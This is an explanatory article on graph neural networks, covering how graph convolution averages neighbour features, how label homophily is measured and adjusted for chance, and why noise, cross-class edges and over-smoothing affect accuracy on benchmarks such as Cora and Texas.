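# Label homophily and graph neural network accuracy: what noisy features and spurious edges cost

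## What does a graph neural network compute, and what is label homophily?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges). *Collective Classification in Network Data* (Sen, Namata and colleagues, 2008) gives the examples of web pages joined by hyperlinks, people joined by friendships, and interacting proteins. For each node, the model computes a list of numbers from the node's own data and its neighbours' data, then uses the list to predict something about the node, such as its class. In a graph with label homophily, most edges join nodes of the same class, so a node's neighbours are good evidence about its class.

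### A citation graph and its prediction task

The standard example is Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine learning papers with 5,429 citations between them. Each paper belongs to one of seven fields, which Grimal (2012) lists as neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based reasoning. Each paper's text is recorded as a row of 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed dictionary, with a 1 if the word occurs in the paper and a 0 if it doesn't. Nearly all the entries are 0. NetSet, an online collection of graph datasets, lists 49,216 word uses in Cora, or about 18 per paper.

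Two matrices hold all of this except the papers' fields. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 wherever a citation joins two papers. The feature matrix X has one row of word indicators per paper. Citations have a direction, but *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treated each one as a symmetric link, and most later work does the same.

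Node classification means predicting the class of each unlabelled node from the graph, the node features and some known labels. Kipf and Welling gave their model the fields of 140 papers as labels, 20 per class. They tested it on 1,000 other papers and used 500 more to choose settings such as the size of the network. During training, the model had every paper's words and every citation, but only those 140 labels.

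### From an MLP to a graph convolutional network

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plain neural network that ignores the graph. One of its layers multiplies the features by a matrix of learned weights W and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry:

H = σ(X W)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of H depends only on one paper's words.

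The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced, adds one operation:

H = σ(S X W)

The averaging matrix S is built from the adjacency matrix by adding a self-loop to every node, so that each paper counts as its own neighbour, and then dividing each row by its sum. Multiplying X by S replaces each paper's features with the mean over the paper and its neighbours. S depends only on the graph, so none of its entries are learned.

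For example, in a graph of five papers, a, b and c are about neural networks, and d and e are about theory. The citations are a–b, a–c, b–c, c–d and d–e. Each paper has one feature, which is 1 if the word "neuron" occurs in it and 0 otherwise. The word occurs only in a and b. Paper c has three neighbours, so its row of S holds 1/4 in the columns for a, b, c and d, and 0 in the column for e. Its new feature value is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

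| Paper | Field | Word occurs | After one averaging | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | neural networks | 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| b | neural networks | 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| c | neural networks | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| d | theory | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| e | theory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper c's own words don't distinguish it from the two theory papers. After one averaging, any threshold between 0 and 0.5 groups it with a and b. The second averaging also has a drawback, because it gives paper d a value of 0.17 through its link to c, although no theory paper contains the word.

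A two-layer GCN, the version that Kipf and Welling used on Cora, applies the layer twice:

Z = softmax(S σ(S X W₁) W₂)

The softmax turns each row of Z into seven probabilities, one per field, that sum to one. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ so that each labelled paper gets a high probability for its true field. Kipf and Welling used 16 hidden units, so W₁ is 1,433 by 16 and W₂ is 16 by 7, for a total of 23,040 weights. Because S appears twice, each prediction depends on papers up to two citations away.

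Researchers call the general scheme message passing. In every layer, each node combines its own vector with its neighbours' vectors. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) splits a layer into a step that aggregates the neighbours' vectors and a step that combines the result with the node's own. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead separates where information moves from what information moves. In a GCN, the averaging matrix determines where information moves, and the product of features and weights determines what moves.

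Kipf and Welling divided the entry for two linked nodes by the square root of the product of the nodes' degrees, counting self-loops, rather than dividing each row by its sum. In the five-paper graph, this changes the entry for c and a from 1/4 to 1/√12, about 0.29. The row for c then sums to 1.12, so the result is no longer strictly an average. *Adapting to Heterophilic Graph Data with Structure-Guided Neighbor Discovery* (Tenorio, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) and *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (Azizpour, Navarro and Segarra, 2025) both derive error bounds for GCNs and use the row-normalised form. From now on, S stands for that form.

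If a graph has no edges, only the self-loops remain, S becomes the identity matrix and the GCN becomes an MLP with the same weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of averaging. When Kipf and Welling removed averaging from both layers, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 55.1% on Cora, but only from 79.0% to 71.4% on Pubmed, a larger citation graph. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar comparison that separates the effect of averaging from that of depth. A one-layer network without the graph reached 53%, and averaging raised that to 71%. A second layer added 3 points to the network without the graph and 9 points to the GCN.

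The accuracy gap between a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) varies between datasets. In experiments by Azizpour and colleagues, the GCN reached 85.8% on Cora and the MLP 74.2%, while on PubMed the two were nearly equal, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

### Measuring homophily

Edge homophily is the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. In the five-paper graph, four of the five citations, all but c–d, join papers in the same field, so edge homophily is 0.8. Tenorio and colleagues calculate a similar value, 0.81, for Cora.

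Node homophily is the fraction of a node's neighbours that share its class, averaged over the nodes. Papers a, b and e score 1, paper c scores 2/3 and paper d scores 1/2, so the average is 0.83. A node without neighbours has no score, and Navuluru and colleagues leave such nodes out of the average.

Edge homophily differs from node homophily because it weights each node's score by its degree, so nodes with many neighbours count for more. The difference can be large. Suppose ten papers in one field all cite one another, which makes 45 edges, and another twenty papers form ten separate pairs, each joined by one citation across fields. Edge homophily is 45/55, or 0.82, but node homophily is only 0.33, because just 10 of the 30 papers have any neighbour in their own field. If a model is scored by the share of nodes it classifies correctly, node homophily gives better warning of possible errors,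 since that score also counts every node equally.

Heterophily is the opposite condition, in which edges mostly join nodes of different classes. Navuluru and colleagues caution that a low homophily score is not enough to establish heterophily, because the score also depends on the number of classes and their sizes. With seven classes of equal size, about one random edge in seven would join nodes of the same class, for an edge homophily of 0.14. With two equal classes, random edges would give 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore means that edges join nodes of the same class much more often than chance if there are seven equal classes, but only as often as chance if there are two. Corrected measures exist that account for this.

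### Spurious, cross-class and missing edges

Edge homophily compares edges with labels and does not measure whether an edge is correct, but researchers often blur this distinction. Tenorio and colleagues call any edge between nodes of different classes a "false positive", and elsewhere refer to "spurious connections" between dissimilar nodes. Both phrases suggest a mistake in the data. Azizpour and colleagues use the neutral term "cross-class edges", although they too introduce these edges as noise in the graph.

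A cross-class edge is simply an edge between nodes of different classes. A spurious edge is one that reflects no real relation, and a missing edge is a real relation that the graph lacks. Whether an edge is genuine and whether it crosses classes are separate matters, so every combination can occur:

| | Within one field | Across two fields |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine edge | A reinforcement-learning paper cites the method it extends | A neural-network paper cites a theory paper for a proof |
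| Spurious edge | Software matches a reference to the wrong paper in the right field | Software matches a reference to a paper in an unrelated field |
| Missing edge | Software fails to match a reference to a paper in the same field | Software fails to match a reference to a paper in another field |

Citation data could plausibly contain errors of this kind, because authors write the same reference in many ways and someone has to work out which paper each one means. McCallum's *Data* offers a separate Cora collection for that problem, in which people grouped the text of citations by hand according to the paper each one refers to.

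At an edge homophily of 0.81, roughly a thousand of Cora's citations cross fields. These citations may be correct, since machine-learning researchers do cite work outside their own field. Kipf and Welling warned that edges need not encode similarity and may contain other information. Spurious citations can also fall within a single field. If software assigned a reference to a paper at random from seven fields of equal size, it would pick the citing paper's field one time in seven. In practice the rate is probably higher, because the titles that software confuses tend to be on related subjects.

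Cleaning a graph is therefore different from making it more homophilic. If a–b in the five-paper graph is a matching error, deleting it corrects the data but lowers edge homophily from 4/5 to 3/4. Restoring a missing citation between b and e in the original graph also lowers homophily, to 4/6. Deleting the genuine citation c–d from the original graph raises homophily to 1 but makes the data less accurate.

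Edges that represent no recorded relation can also raise homophily. Tenorio and colleagues built new graphs by linking nodes with similar positions in the original graph, such as similar numbers of neighbours and triangles. On Texas, a small heterophilic benchmark, edge homophily rose from 0.06 to 0.61. The new graph would be useless as a record of the original links, but a GCN may well do better with it. Likewise, two unlinked nodes of the same class are not missing an edge unless the data left out a real relation between them.

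### Noise and variation in features

"Noise" in the features can also mean two things. Measurement noise is a difference between the recorded features and the true ones. If a scanning error garbles the word "gradient", Cora has a 0 where it should have a 1. Ordinary variation within a class is a difference between correct records of papers in the same class. For example, a reinforcement-learning paper about robots uses different words from one about board games.

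Some experiments add noise to node features on purpose. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) generated artificial data and flipped 20% of node features to resemble the opposite class. The researchers know which values are wrong because they changed them, but nobody has a list of the wrong values in a real dataset.

Theoretical work usually measures noise as the distance between a node's features and the mean of its class, which combines measurement noise with real variation among the nodes in a class. In Cora, even with perfect records, that distance would be zero only if all papers in a field used the same dictionary words. If 30% of a field's papers use a word, the class mean for that word is 0.3, but each paper's value is either 0 or 1. Better data collection would reduce the measurement noise but not the variation. Not all of the variation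 is harmful, since a word that only some reinforcement-learning papers use still helps to identify those papers if other fields rarely use it.

### Two ways to measure the size of a matrix

Abbahaddou defines two measures of matrix size that are used in bounds on a GCN's error. Each measure gives the size of a feature, edge or weight matrix as a single number.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has a Frobenius norm of √(9 + 1), about 3.16. It triples the length of (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and lengthens no vector by more than a factor of 3, so its spectral norm is 3. The spectral norm of any matrix is at most its Frobenius norm.

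The Frobenius norm of an adjacency matrix depends only on the number of edges, while the spectral norm also depends on how concentrated they are. If two papers have one citation between them, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its Frobenius norm is √2, and its spectral norm is 1 because multiplying by the matrix swaps a vector's two entries without changing the vector's length. A hundred edges give a Frobenius norm of √200, about 14.1, wherever they lie, because each undirected edge puts two ones in the matrix. The spectral norm is 1 if the edges join a hundred separate pairs of papers, and 10 if they all meet at a single paper.

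The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix limits how much the layer can increase the distance between two nodes' averaged features. If the averaged features of two papers are 0.5 apart and the matrix has spectral norm 3, they are at most 1.5 apart after multiplication. The ReLU cannot increase that distance. The same limit applies whether the original difference came from a garbled word, a citation across fields or a real difference in subject.

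## Why does averaging over same-class neighbours improve predictions?

Averaging a node's features with its neighbours' cancels part of the noise, because different nodes deviate from their class means in different directions. It also pulls the node's features towards those of other classes when some of its neighbours belong to them. Predictions improve if averaging reduces the noise proportionally more than it reduces the difference between the class means.

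### Signal and noise in a neighbourhood average

Suppose a graph has two equally common classes and one feature per node. The feature has mean +m in one class and −m in the other, and each node's value includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. Without the graph, the best classifier uses the sign of the node's feature. It is wrong with probability 1 − Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If m = s, the error rate is 15.9%.

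Now replace the feature with the average over the node and its d neighbours. Let h be the share of these d + 1 nodes that belong to the node's own class. The own-class nodes contribute hm to the mean and the others contribute −(1 − h)m, so the average has mean (2h − 1)m. The noise of d + 1 independent nodes partly cancels, which leaves a standard deviation of s/√(d + 1). The ratio of signal to noise therefore changes from m/s to

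(2h − 1) √(d + 1) · m/s

Averaging helps when |2h − 1| √(d + 1) is greater than 1. The condition uses the absolute value because, when h is well below one half, averaging makes the two classes swap sides, and a trained classifier can learn the swap. A later section covers this case.

For a node with eight neighbours and m = s, the results are:

| Own-class nodes among the nine | h | Mean of the average | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error |
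|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | m | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.78m | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.56m | 1.67 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33m | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.11m | 0.33 | 36.9% |

Averaging breaks even when six of the nine nodes, counting the node itself, belong to the node's class. At five of nine, half of its neighbours share its class, and averaging more than doubles the error. With more neighbours, averaging helps at a lower h. The threshold is 0.75 with 3 neighbours and 0.6 with 24.

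More classes also make averaging safer if the cross-class neighbours are spread evenly over the other classes. With C classes, averaging multiplies the distance between two class means by h − (1 − h)/(C − 1), compared with 2h − 1 for two classes. At h = 5/9, this factor is 0.48 with seven classes and 0.11 with two. Multiplying by √9 to account for the reduction in noise gives 1.44 with seven classes, which is above 1, so averaging helps, whereas with two classes it would do harm.

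Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, proved that averaging over neighbours can make classes easier to separate in random graphs. In their model, an edge joins two nodes with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. Averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by (p − q)/(p + q), or 2h − 1 where h = p/(p + q), and divides the noise variance by roughly the average degree D. They studied when a single flat boundary can put every labelled node on the correct side, which is a stricter goal than a low error rate. If the noise has standard deviation 1, this requires the class means to be roughly 1 apart without the graph, but only about 1/√D apart after averaging.

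The proof requires p to exceed q by a fixed proportion, and the average degree to grow faster than the squared logarithm of the number of nodes. Cora's papers have only about four citation links each, so the theorem offers guidance for Cora but no guarantee. Baranwal and colleagues also note that averaging can do harm when the graph is very noisy and the features are not, which matches the bottom row of the table. *Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) extends this approach by defining a signal-to-noise ratio for each node at each layer of a message-passing network.

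### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the noise of different nodes is independent. Papers that cite one another often share a topic within their field, so they may deviate from the field's mean in the same direction, and averaging can't cancel a shared deviation. If the noise of every pair of the nine nodes has a correlation of 0.2, the error at h = 8/9 is 7.4% instead of 1.0%.

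It also assumes the same h for every node. If h is instead 1 for half of the nodes and 7/9 for the other half, the average is still 8/9, but the overall error rises to 2.5%, because the error increases more for nodes in mixed neighbourhoods than it decreases for the others. Two graphs with the same average homophily can therefore differ in how much averaging helps.

Real graphs also have unequal degrees. Averaging reduces the noise for a paper with two neighbours only to s/√3, whatever the average degree of the graph. *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (2023) analyses random graphs with unequal degrees and proves that a flat boundary separates the classes after averaging, but only for nodes above a degree threshold.

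### Averaging as a low-pass filter

In signal processing terms, averaging over neighbours can also be described as a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and weakens the rapid ones. On a graph, a signal is one number per node, such as a column of the feature matrix X, and it changes rapidly if linked nodes have very different values.

The graph Laplacian, L = D − A, measures this variation, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. For a signal x, xᵀLx is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the values at the two ends. If x is 1 for nodes in one class and 0 for all others, this sum is the number of edges that leave the class. In the five-paper graph, the signal that marks the neural-network papers has a variation of 1, because only the citation c–d leaves that class. High label homophily therefore means that the labels form a smooth signal.

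The frequency of a signal, λ, is its variation divided by the sum of its squared values, with each node's squared value weighted by the node's degree plus one. In the five-paper graph, averaging lowers the frequency of the feature for the word "neuron" from 0.33 to 0.08.

Each round of averaging multiplies a signal by S = I − (D + I)⁻¹L. Certain signals, called eigenvectors, keep their shape, and S multiplies one with frequency λ by 1 − λ. Any other signal is a sum of eigenvectors, so K rounds of averaging multiply each component by (1 − λ)ᴷ. After two rounds, a component with frequency 0.1 keeps 81% of its size, one with frequency 0.5 keeps 25%, and one with frequency 1 disappears.

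The two-class calculation is a special case. If every node has d neighbours and the same h, the class signal of +m and −m is an eigenvector with frequency 2(1 − h), which is 0.22 at h = 8/9 and 0.89 at h = 5/9. Averaging therefore multiplies the signal by 2h − 1. Independent noise contains all frequencies, so averaging removes more of the noise than of a smooth class signal.

In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested how much of a GCN's accuracy comes from this filter alone. Their model, Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), averages the features K times, with no nonlinearity between rounds, and then applies a linear classifier. It performed about as well as a GCN on citation and social networks, which suggests that averaging accounts for most of the GCN's advantage there.

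Self-loops make the filter more reliable. Take two papers linked only to each other, with feature values +1 and −1. Without self-loops, each paper takes the other's value, so the values swap and the difference between them stays the same. With self-loops, each paper also includes its own value in the average, and both values become 0. The self-loops lower the frequency λ from 2 to 1, so the factor 1 − λ goes from −1 to 0. Wu, Zhang and colleagues proved that self-loops lower the largest frequency of any graph without isolated nodes. On Cora it falls from 2 to about 1.5. NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, extended the proof to every nonzero frequency. They also warned against very heavy self-loops, which push all frequencies towards 0. S is then close to the identity matrix, so averaging changes almost nothing.

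Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that GCNs favour smooth signals but object that lower eigenvalues don't prove it, because a low-pass filter has to pass low frequencies more strongly than high ones. The factor 1 − λ meets this objection for S, but "low-pass" is only approximately right, because a component with frequency 1.5 keeps half of its size with the sign reversed, while one with frequency 1 disappears. Jiang and colleagues also argue that graph frequencies lack much of the meaning of ordinary ones, since a graph has no equivalent of shifting a sound in time. This weakens the analogy with sound but doesn't affect the algebra.

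The best choice of self-loops depends on the graph. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* (2022) considers negative self-loops, which subtract a node's own features and produce a high-pass filter that suits heterophilic graphs. In *Learning from Heterophilic Graphs* (2025), extra positive self-loops raised a GCN's accuracy on the heterophilic benchmarks Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin and Actor, but lowered it on newer heterophilic graphs. The paper attributes both results to the resulting shift in frequencies. The gains may also arise because extra self-loops give a node's own features more weight, which makes the GCN behave more like an MLP.

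### NT and Maehara's theorems

NT and Maehara assumed that the observed features are the sum of true features X̄ and noise Z. The true features are smooth, with frequency at most ε ≪ 1, and contain enough information to predict the classes. The noise is Gaussian and equally strong at every frequency.

Their Lemma 5 bounds the distance between the true features and the observed features after k rounds of averaging. With probability at least 1 − δ,

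‖X̄ − SᵏX‖ ≤ √(kε) ‖X̄‖ + O(√(log(1/δ) R(2k))) E‖Z‖

Here ‖·‖ is a version of the Frobenius norm that gives high-degree nodes more weight, and E‖Z‖ is the expected size of the noise. R(2k) is the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after 2k steps.

The term with ε is the bias, or the damage that averaging does to the true features. It grows with k because each round blurs them a little more. The lemma's bound on this damage is loose. For one round, the actual damage is at most ε‖X̄‖, so at ε = 0.22 the lemma uses a factor of 0.47 where 0.22 would be enough.

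The R(2k) term is the variance, the noise that remains. If every node has d neighbours and a self-loop, a walk returns after two steps with probability 1/(d + 1), since one of the d + 1 choices at the second step leads back. The square root of this probability is 1/√(d + 1), the same reduction as in the two-class calculation. More rounds average over more nodes and lower R(2k). The best k balances bias against variance and grows only logarithmically as the noise increases or the true features become smoother.

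Theorems 7 and 8 extend this to predictions. NT and Maehara proposed a graph filter neural network (gfNN), which averages the features k times and passes the result to an ordinary MLP. Theorem 7 bounds the difference between its output and that of an MLP with the same weights applied to the true features. The bound is of order √ε times the expected size of the noise and the spectral norms of the two weight matrices. Theorem 8 gives a similar bound for a two-layer GCN, with the fourth root of ε in place of the square root.

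As stated, Theorem 8 is too strong. Its bound goes to zero as ε does, however noisy the features are, but averaging twice over a few nodes always leaves some noise. The last line of the proof has a term, R(2) times the size of the noise, that is missing from the theorem. According to Lemma 5, the factor should be √R(2) instead of R(2), which is one third if every node has eight neighbours. The corrected bound still supports the claim that a GCN reduces noise, but not the claim that it comes close to an MLP with perfect features.

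Both theorems assume fixed weights, so they don't cover training. They account for homophily only by assuming that the true features are smooth, whereas the perturbation bound discussed later counts cross-class edges directly.

### Rebuilding features from a few frequencies

NT and Maehara tested their assumption on the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.01 or 0.05 to the features and split the result into frequency components. They rebuilt the features from only the lowest frequencies and trained a two-layer MLP on them. The MLP never used the graph, so any change in accuracy came from the choice of frequencies.

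Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest 20% of the spectrum, and on Cora the higher frequencies only reduced accuracy. The added noise did little harm when the MLP used only the low frequencies. The gap between the gfNN and an MLP using the original features was also larger on Cora than on Citeseer or Pubmed, which NT and Maehara took as a sign that Cora's features are noisier.

In another test, which compared complete models, added noise reduced the GCN's accuracy more than that of SGC or the gfNN, which both average the features twice before applying any learned weights. In a GCN, the first weight matrix is trained on features averaged only once, so it has more noise to overfit.

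But averaging could not replace a nonlinear classifier. On artificial data whose two classes formed two circles, SGC scored 54.5%, barely better than guessing, while the GCN reached 83.9% and the gfNN 84.6%.

From these results, NT and Maehara concluded in 2019 that graph neural networks only perform low-pass filtering and use the graph only to remove noise from the features. The three real graphs in their frequency experiment were all citation networks with fairly smooth labels, so the experiment could not show what happens when labels often differ across edges.

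### What later work changed

A year later, the same two researchers and a colleague wrote that the low-frequency assumption "is not true in general". NT, Maehara and Murata (2020), in *Adaptive Stacked Graph Filter*, measured the frequencies of labels and features on a scale from 0 to 2, on which random noise averages about 1. They also compared an MLP with SGC using two rounds of averaging:

| Graph | Label frequency | Feature frequency | MLP accuracy | SGC accuracy |
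|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.23 | 0.91 | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| Citeseer | 0.27 | 0.81 | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Pubmed | 0.55 | 0.87 | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Wisconsin | 0.87 | 0.89 | 83.7% | 56.3% |
| Texas | 0.98 | 0.84 | 80.3% | 51.5% |

The features have similar frequencies in all five graphs, not far below those of random noise. The label frequencies differ much more. Averaging improves accuracy on the three graphs with smooth labels and lowers it by over 25 percentage points on Wisconsin and Texas. Those two graphs have only 251 and 183 nodes, but the losses are several times the variation between runs. Label frequency doesn't fully explain the effect of averaging, since Cora and Citeseer have similar label frequencies but very different gains.

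Wisconsin also shows that high-frequency parts of the features are not always noise, since an MLP can predict most of its classes from features that averaging would blur. NT and colleagues built a model that learns its own filter. On Wisconsin, it learned to do almost no averaging and scored 87.1%.

In *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022) showed that even simple graph convolutions can amplify high frequencies. The network needs a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, and weights with negative eigenvalues. A residual layer with a single weight w multiplies a component of frequency λ by 1 + w(1 − λ). If w = −1, the factor is λ, so smooth components shrink and rapidly varying ones grow. Without the residual connection, the factor is w(1 − λ), and changing w does not alter the balance between frequencies. NT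 and Maehara's description therefore fits SGC and a plain linear GCN, but not graph neural networks in general.

### Why repeated averaging erases class differences

Repeated averaging removes differences between classes as well as noise. In the five-paper graph, the values for "neuron" in paper c, on neural networks, and paper d, on theory, are 0.50 apart after one round but only 0.05 apart after ten. All five values approach 0.40, the average of the original values weighted by degree plus one. On any connected graph with self-loops, repeated averaging shrinks every component with a nonzero frequency towards zero, leaving only a constant.

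Too many rounds of averaging make the classes harder to tell apart, a problem called over-smoothing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, explained why it can begin after only a few layers. In a random graph with two classes, where p and q are the probabilities of an edge within and between classes, every round multiplies the distance between the class means by (p − q)/(p + q). Further rounds reduce noise only if they reach new nodes, and in most real networks a few steps reach nearly every node. Even a perfect average over all N nodes leaves noise of s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the noise at a single node.

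For sufficiently dense random graphs, they showed that averaging stops reducing noise after on the order of log N/log log N rounds, where N is the number of nodes. They put this at about 8 rounds for a million nodes using base-10 logarithms, but natural logarithms would give about 5. The formula therefore shows how slowly the limit grows with N, not its exact value. Wu, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, where the distances between class means kept shrinking with more rounds while the variation within classes levelled off early.

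A classifier can still separate classes when the difference between them is small. After ten rounds in the five-paper graph, a threshold of 0.40 separates the neural-network papers from the theory papers. But as the difference shrinks, the classifier needs a more precise threshold and larger weights. With h = 8/9 and two classes, 64 rounds shrink the difference to about one ten-millionth of its original size, which is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use.

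Deep GCNs lose accuracy partly because they are hard to train. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared networks in which every layer had its own weights with a design that averaged the features repeatedly and trained only a final classifier. The two performed equally well when shallow, but beyond ten layers the design that trained only a classifier lost much less accuracy.

In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) measured how accuracy fell with depth in trained networks. On Cora, a GCN scored 77.1% with 2 layers, 74.3% with 4, 36.0% with 8 and 31.9% with 16, 32 or 64. The identical scores from 16 layers onward suggest that the network was assigning every paper to the same class. On Pubmed the decline was slower, from 87.7% with 2 layers to 83.0% with 8 and 40.5% with 64.

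They doubt that over-smoothing is the main cause. On two other graphs, accuracy fell before the nodes' vectors became similar, which could mean that distant nodes carry little information about a node's class. They also tested GCNII, a variant that mixes each node's initial vector back in at every layer. It scored 76.3% on Cora with both 2 and 64 layers, so keeping the vectors distinct prevented the loss of accuracy, but the extra 62 rounds of averaging didn't improve it.

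## How homophilic are the benchmark graphs, and does the measure matter?

The standard citation graphs are strongly homophilic by every common measure. Many graphs that researchers call heterophilic have about as many same-class edges as random wiring would produce. Edge homophily doesn't show this because it depends on how many classes a graph has and how large they are. Adjusted homophily corrects for both. It is 1 if every edge joins nodes of the same class, about 0 if edges are placed independently of class, and negative if edges join different classes more often than chance.

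### Values for fourteen graphs

Platonov, Babenko and colleagues calculated both measures for the citation graphs and Actor in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022). Platonov, Diskin and colleagues introduced the table's last five graphs in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023). The values for Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell come from Maji, Gaur and Durai's *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026), and those for Chameleon and Squirrel from *Representation Learning on Heterophilic Graph with Directional Neighborhood Attention* (2024). The random-wiring column can be calculated from the two homophily columns.

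| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Edge homophily | Expected from random wiring | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Texas | 183 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.29 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Cornell | 183 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
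| Squirrel | 5,201 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Actor | 7,600 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| roman-empire | 22,662 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| minesweeper | 10,000 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| tolokers | 11,758 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| questions | 48,921 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell are graphs of web pages from university computer science departments, and the classes are student, faculty, staff, course and project. In all three, links between pages of different classes are clearly more common than chance would predict. Texas has an adjusted homophily of −0.29. If each of its 279 links were an independent random draw, the value would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.04, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

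Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia articles on those animals, sorted into five classes by monthly traffic. Actor links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. In all three, knowing that two nodes are linked barely helps predict whether they share a class. Amazon-ratings, which links products that people buy together and classes them by average rating, is slightly homophilic.

### Subtracting what random wiring would produce

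To find the number of same-class edges expected by chance, imagine cutting every edge in half and rejoining the ends at random. Each node keeps its degree. Let p_k be the share of all edge ends that belong to nodes of class k. In a large graph, a random edge has both ends in class k with probability p_k², so the expected edge homophily is

B = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²

Adjusted homophily subtracts this baseline and rescales the result so that a perfectly homophilic graph scores 1:

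h_adj = (h_edge − B)/(1 − B)

In the five-paper graph, the neural-network papers have 7 of the 10 edge ends and the theory papers have 3. The baseline is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so an edge homophily of 0.8 becomes an adjusted homophily of (0.8 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

When classes differ in size, 80% of edges can join nodes of the same class by chance alone. Suppose 1,000 papers all have the same number of citation links, and 887 are about neural networks and 113 about theory. A random edge joins two neural-network papers with probability 0.887² = 0.787 and two theory papers with probability 0.113² = 0.013, so the baseline for same-class edges is 0.80. If the measured edge homophily is also 0.80, adjusted homophily is 0. Both kinds of paper then have the same mix of neighbours, about 89% neural networks and 11% theory, so a paper's neighbours don't help predict its field. PubMed has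 the same edge homophily, but its baseline is only 0.37.

The Minesweeper benchmark has no more edge homophily than random labels would give. Its nodes are the cells of a 100 × 100 grid, and a random 20% of them are mines, so the expected edge homophily is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the measured value. The choice of measure can also change how graphs rank. In the 2022 paper by Platonov and colleagues, a network of GitHub users with two classes has higher edge homophily than ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 40 classes (0.85 against 0.65), but lower adjusted homophily (0.38 against 0.59).

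The baseline uses edge ends instead of node counts because classes can differ in average degree. In the questions graph, whose nodes are users of a question-answering website, 97% of users belong to the class that stayed active. Node counts would give a baseline of 0.94, which would make the graph's edge homophily of 0.84 look strongly heterophilic. But the other 3% of users account for about 9% of the edge ends, which lowers the baseline to 0.84 and brings adjusted homophily close to 0.

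Adjusted homophily is the same statistic as the assortativity coefficient, its older name in network science. It also equals Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, if the class at one end of each edge is treated as a prediction of the class at the other.

### Class homophily and its counterexample

In 2021, Lim and colleagues proposed another correction, now often called class homophily. For each class, it takes the share of the class's edge ends that lead to the same class and subtracts the class's share of all nodes. It replaces negative differences with 0, adds up the rest and divides by the number of classes minus one.

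Platonov and colleagues built a graph that has positive class homophily even though it is not homophilic. Four red nodes all link to one another, and each also links to three blue nodes that have no other neighbours. Red nodes therefore have as many blue neighbours as red ones, and blue nodes have only red neighbours. Half of the red nodes' neighbours are red, but only 4 of the 16 nodes are red, so the red class contributes 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The blue class would contribute 0 − 3/4, but the formula replaces negative values with 0. Class homophily is therefore 0.25. In larger versions of the graph it approaches 0.5, while adjusted homophily is −0.5 at every size.

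The example shows that class homophily discards evidence of heterophily and that its baseline ignores node degrees. The second fault is enough to make the measure misleading. If two classes have equal numbers of nodes but one has three times the average degree of the other, random wiring gives an expected class homophily of 0.25.

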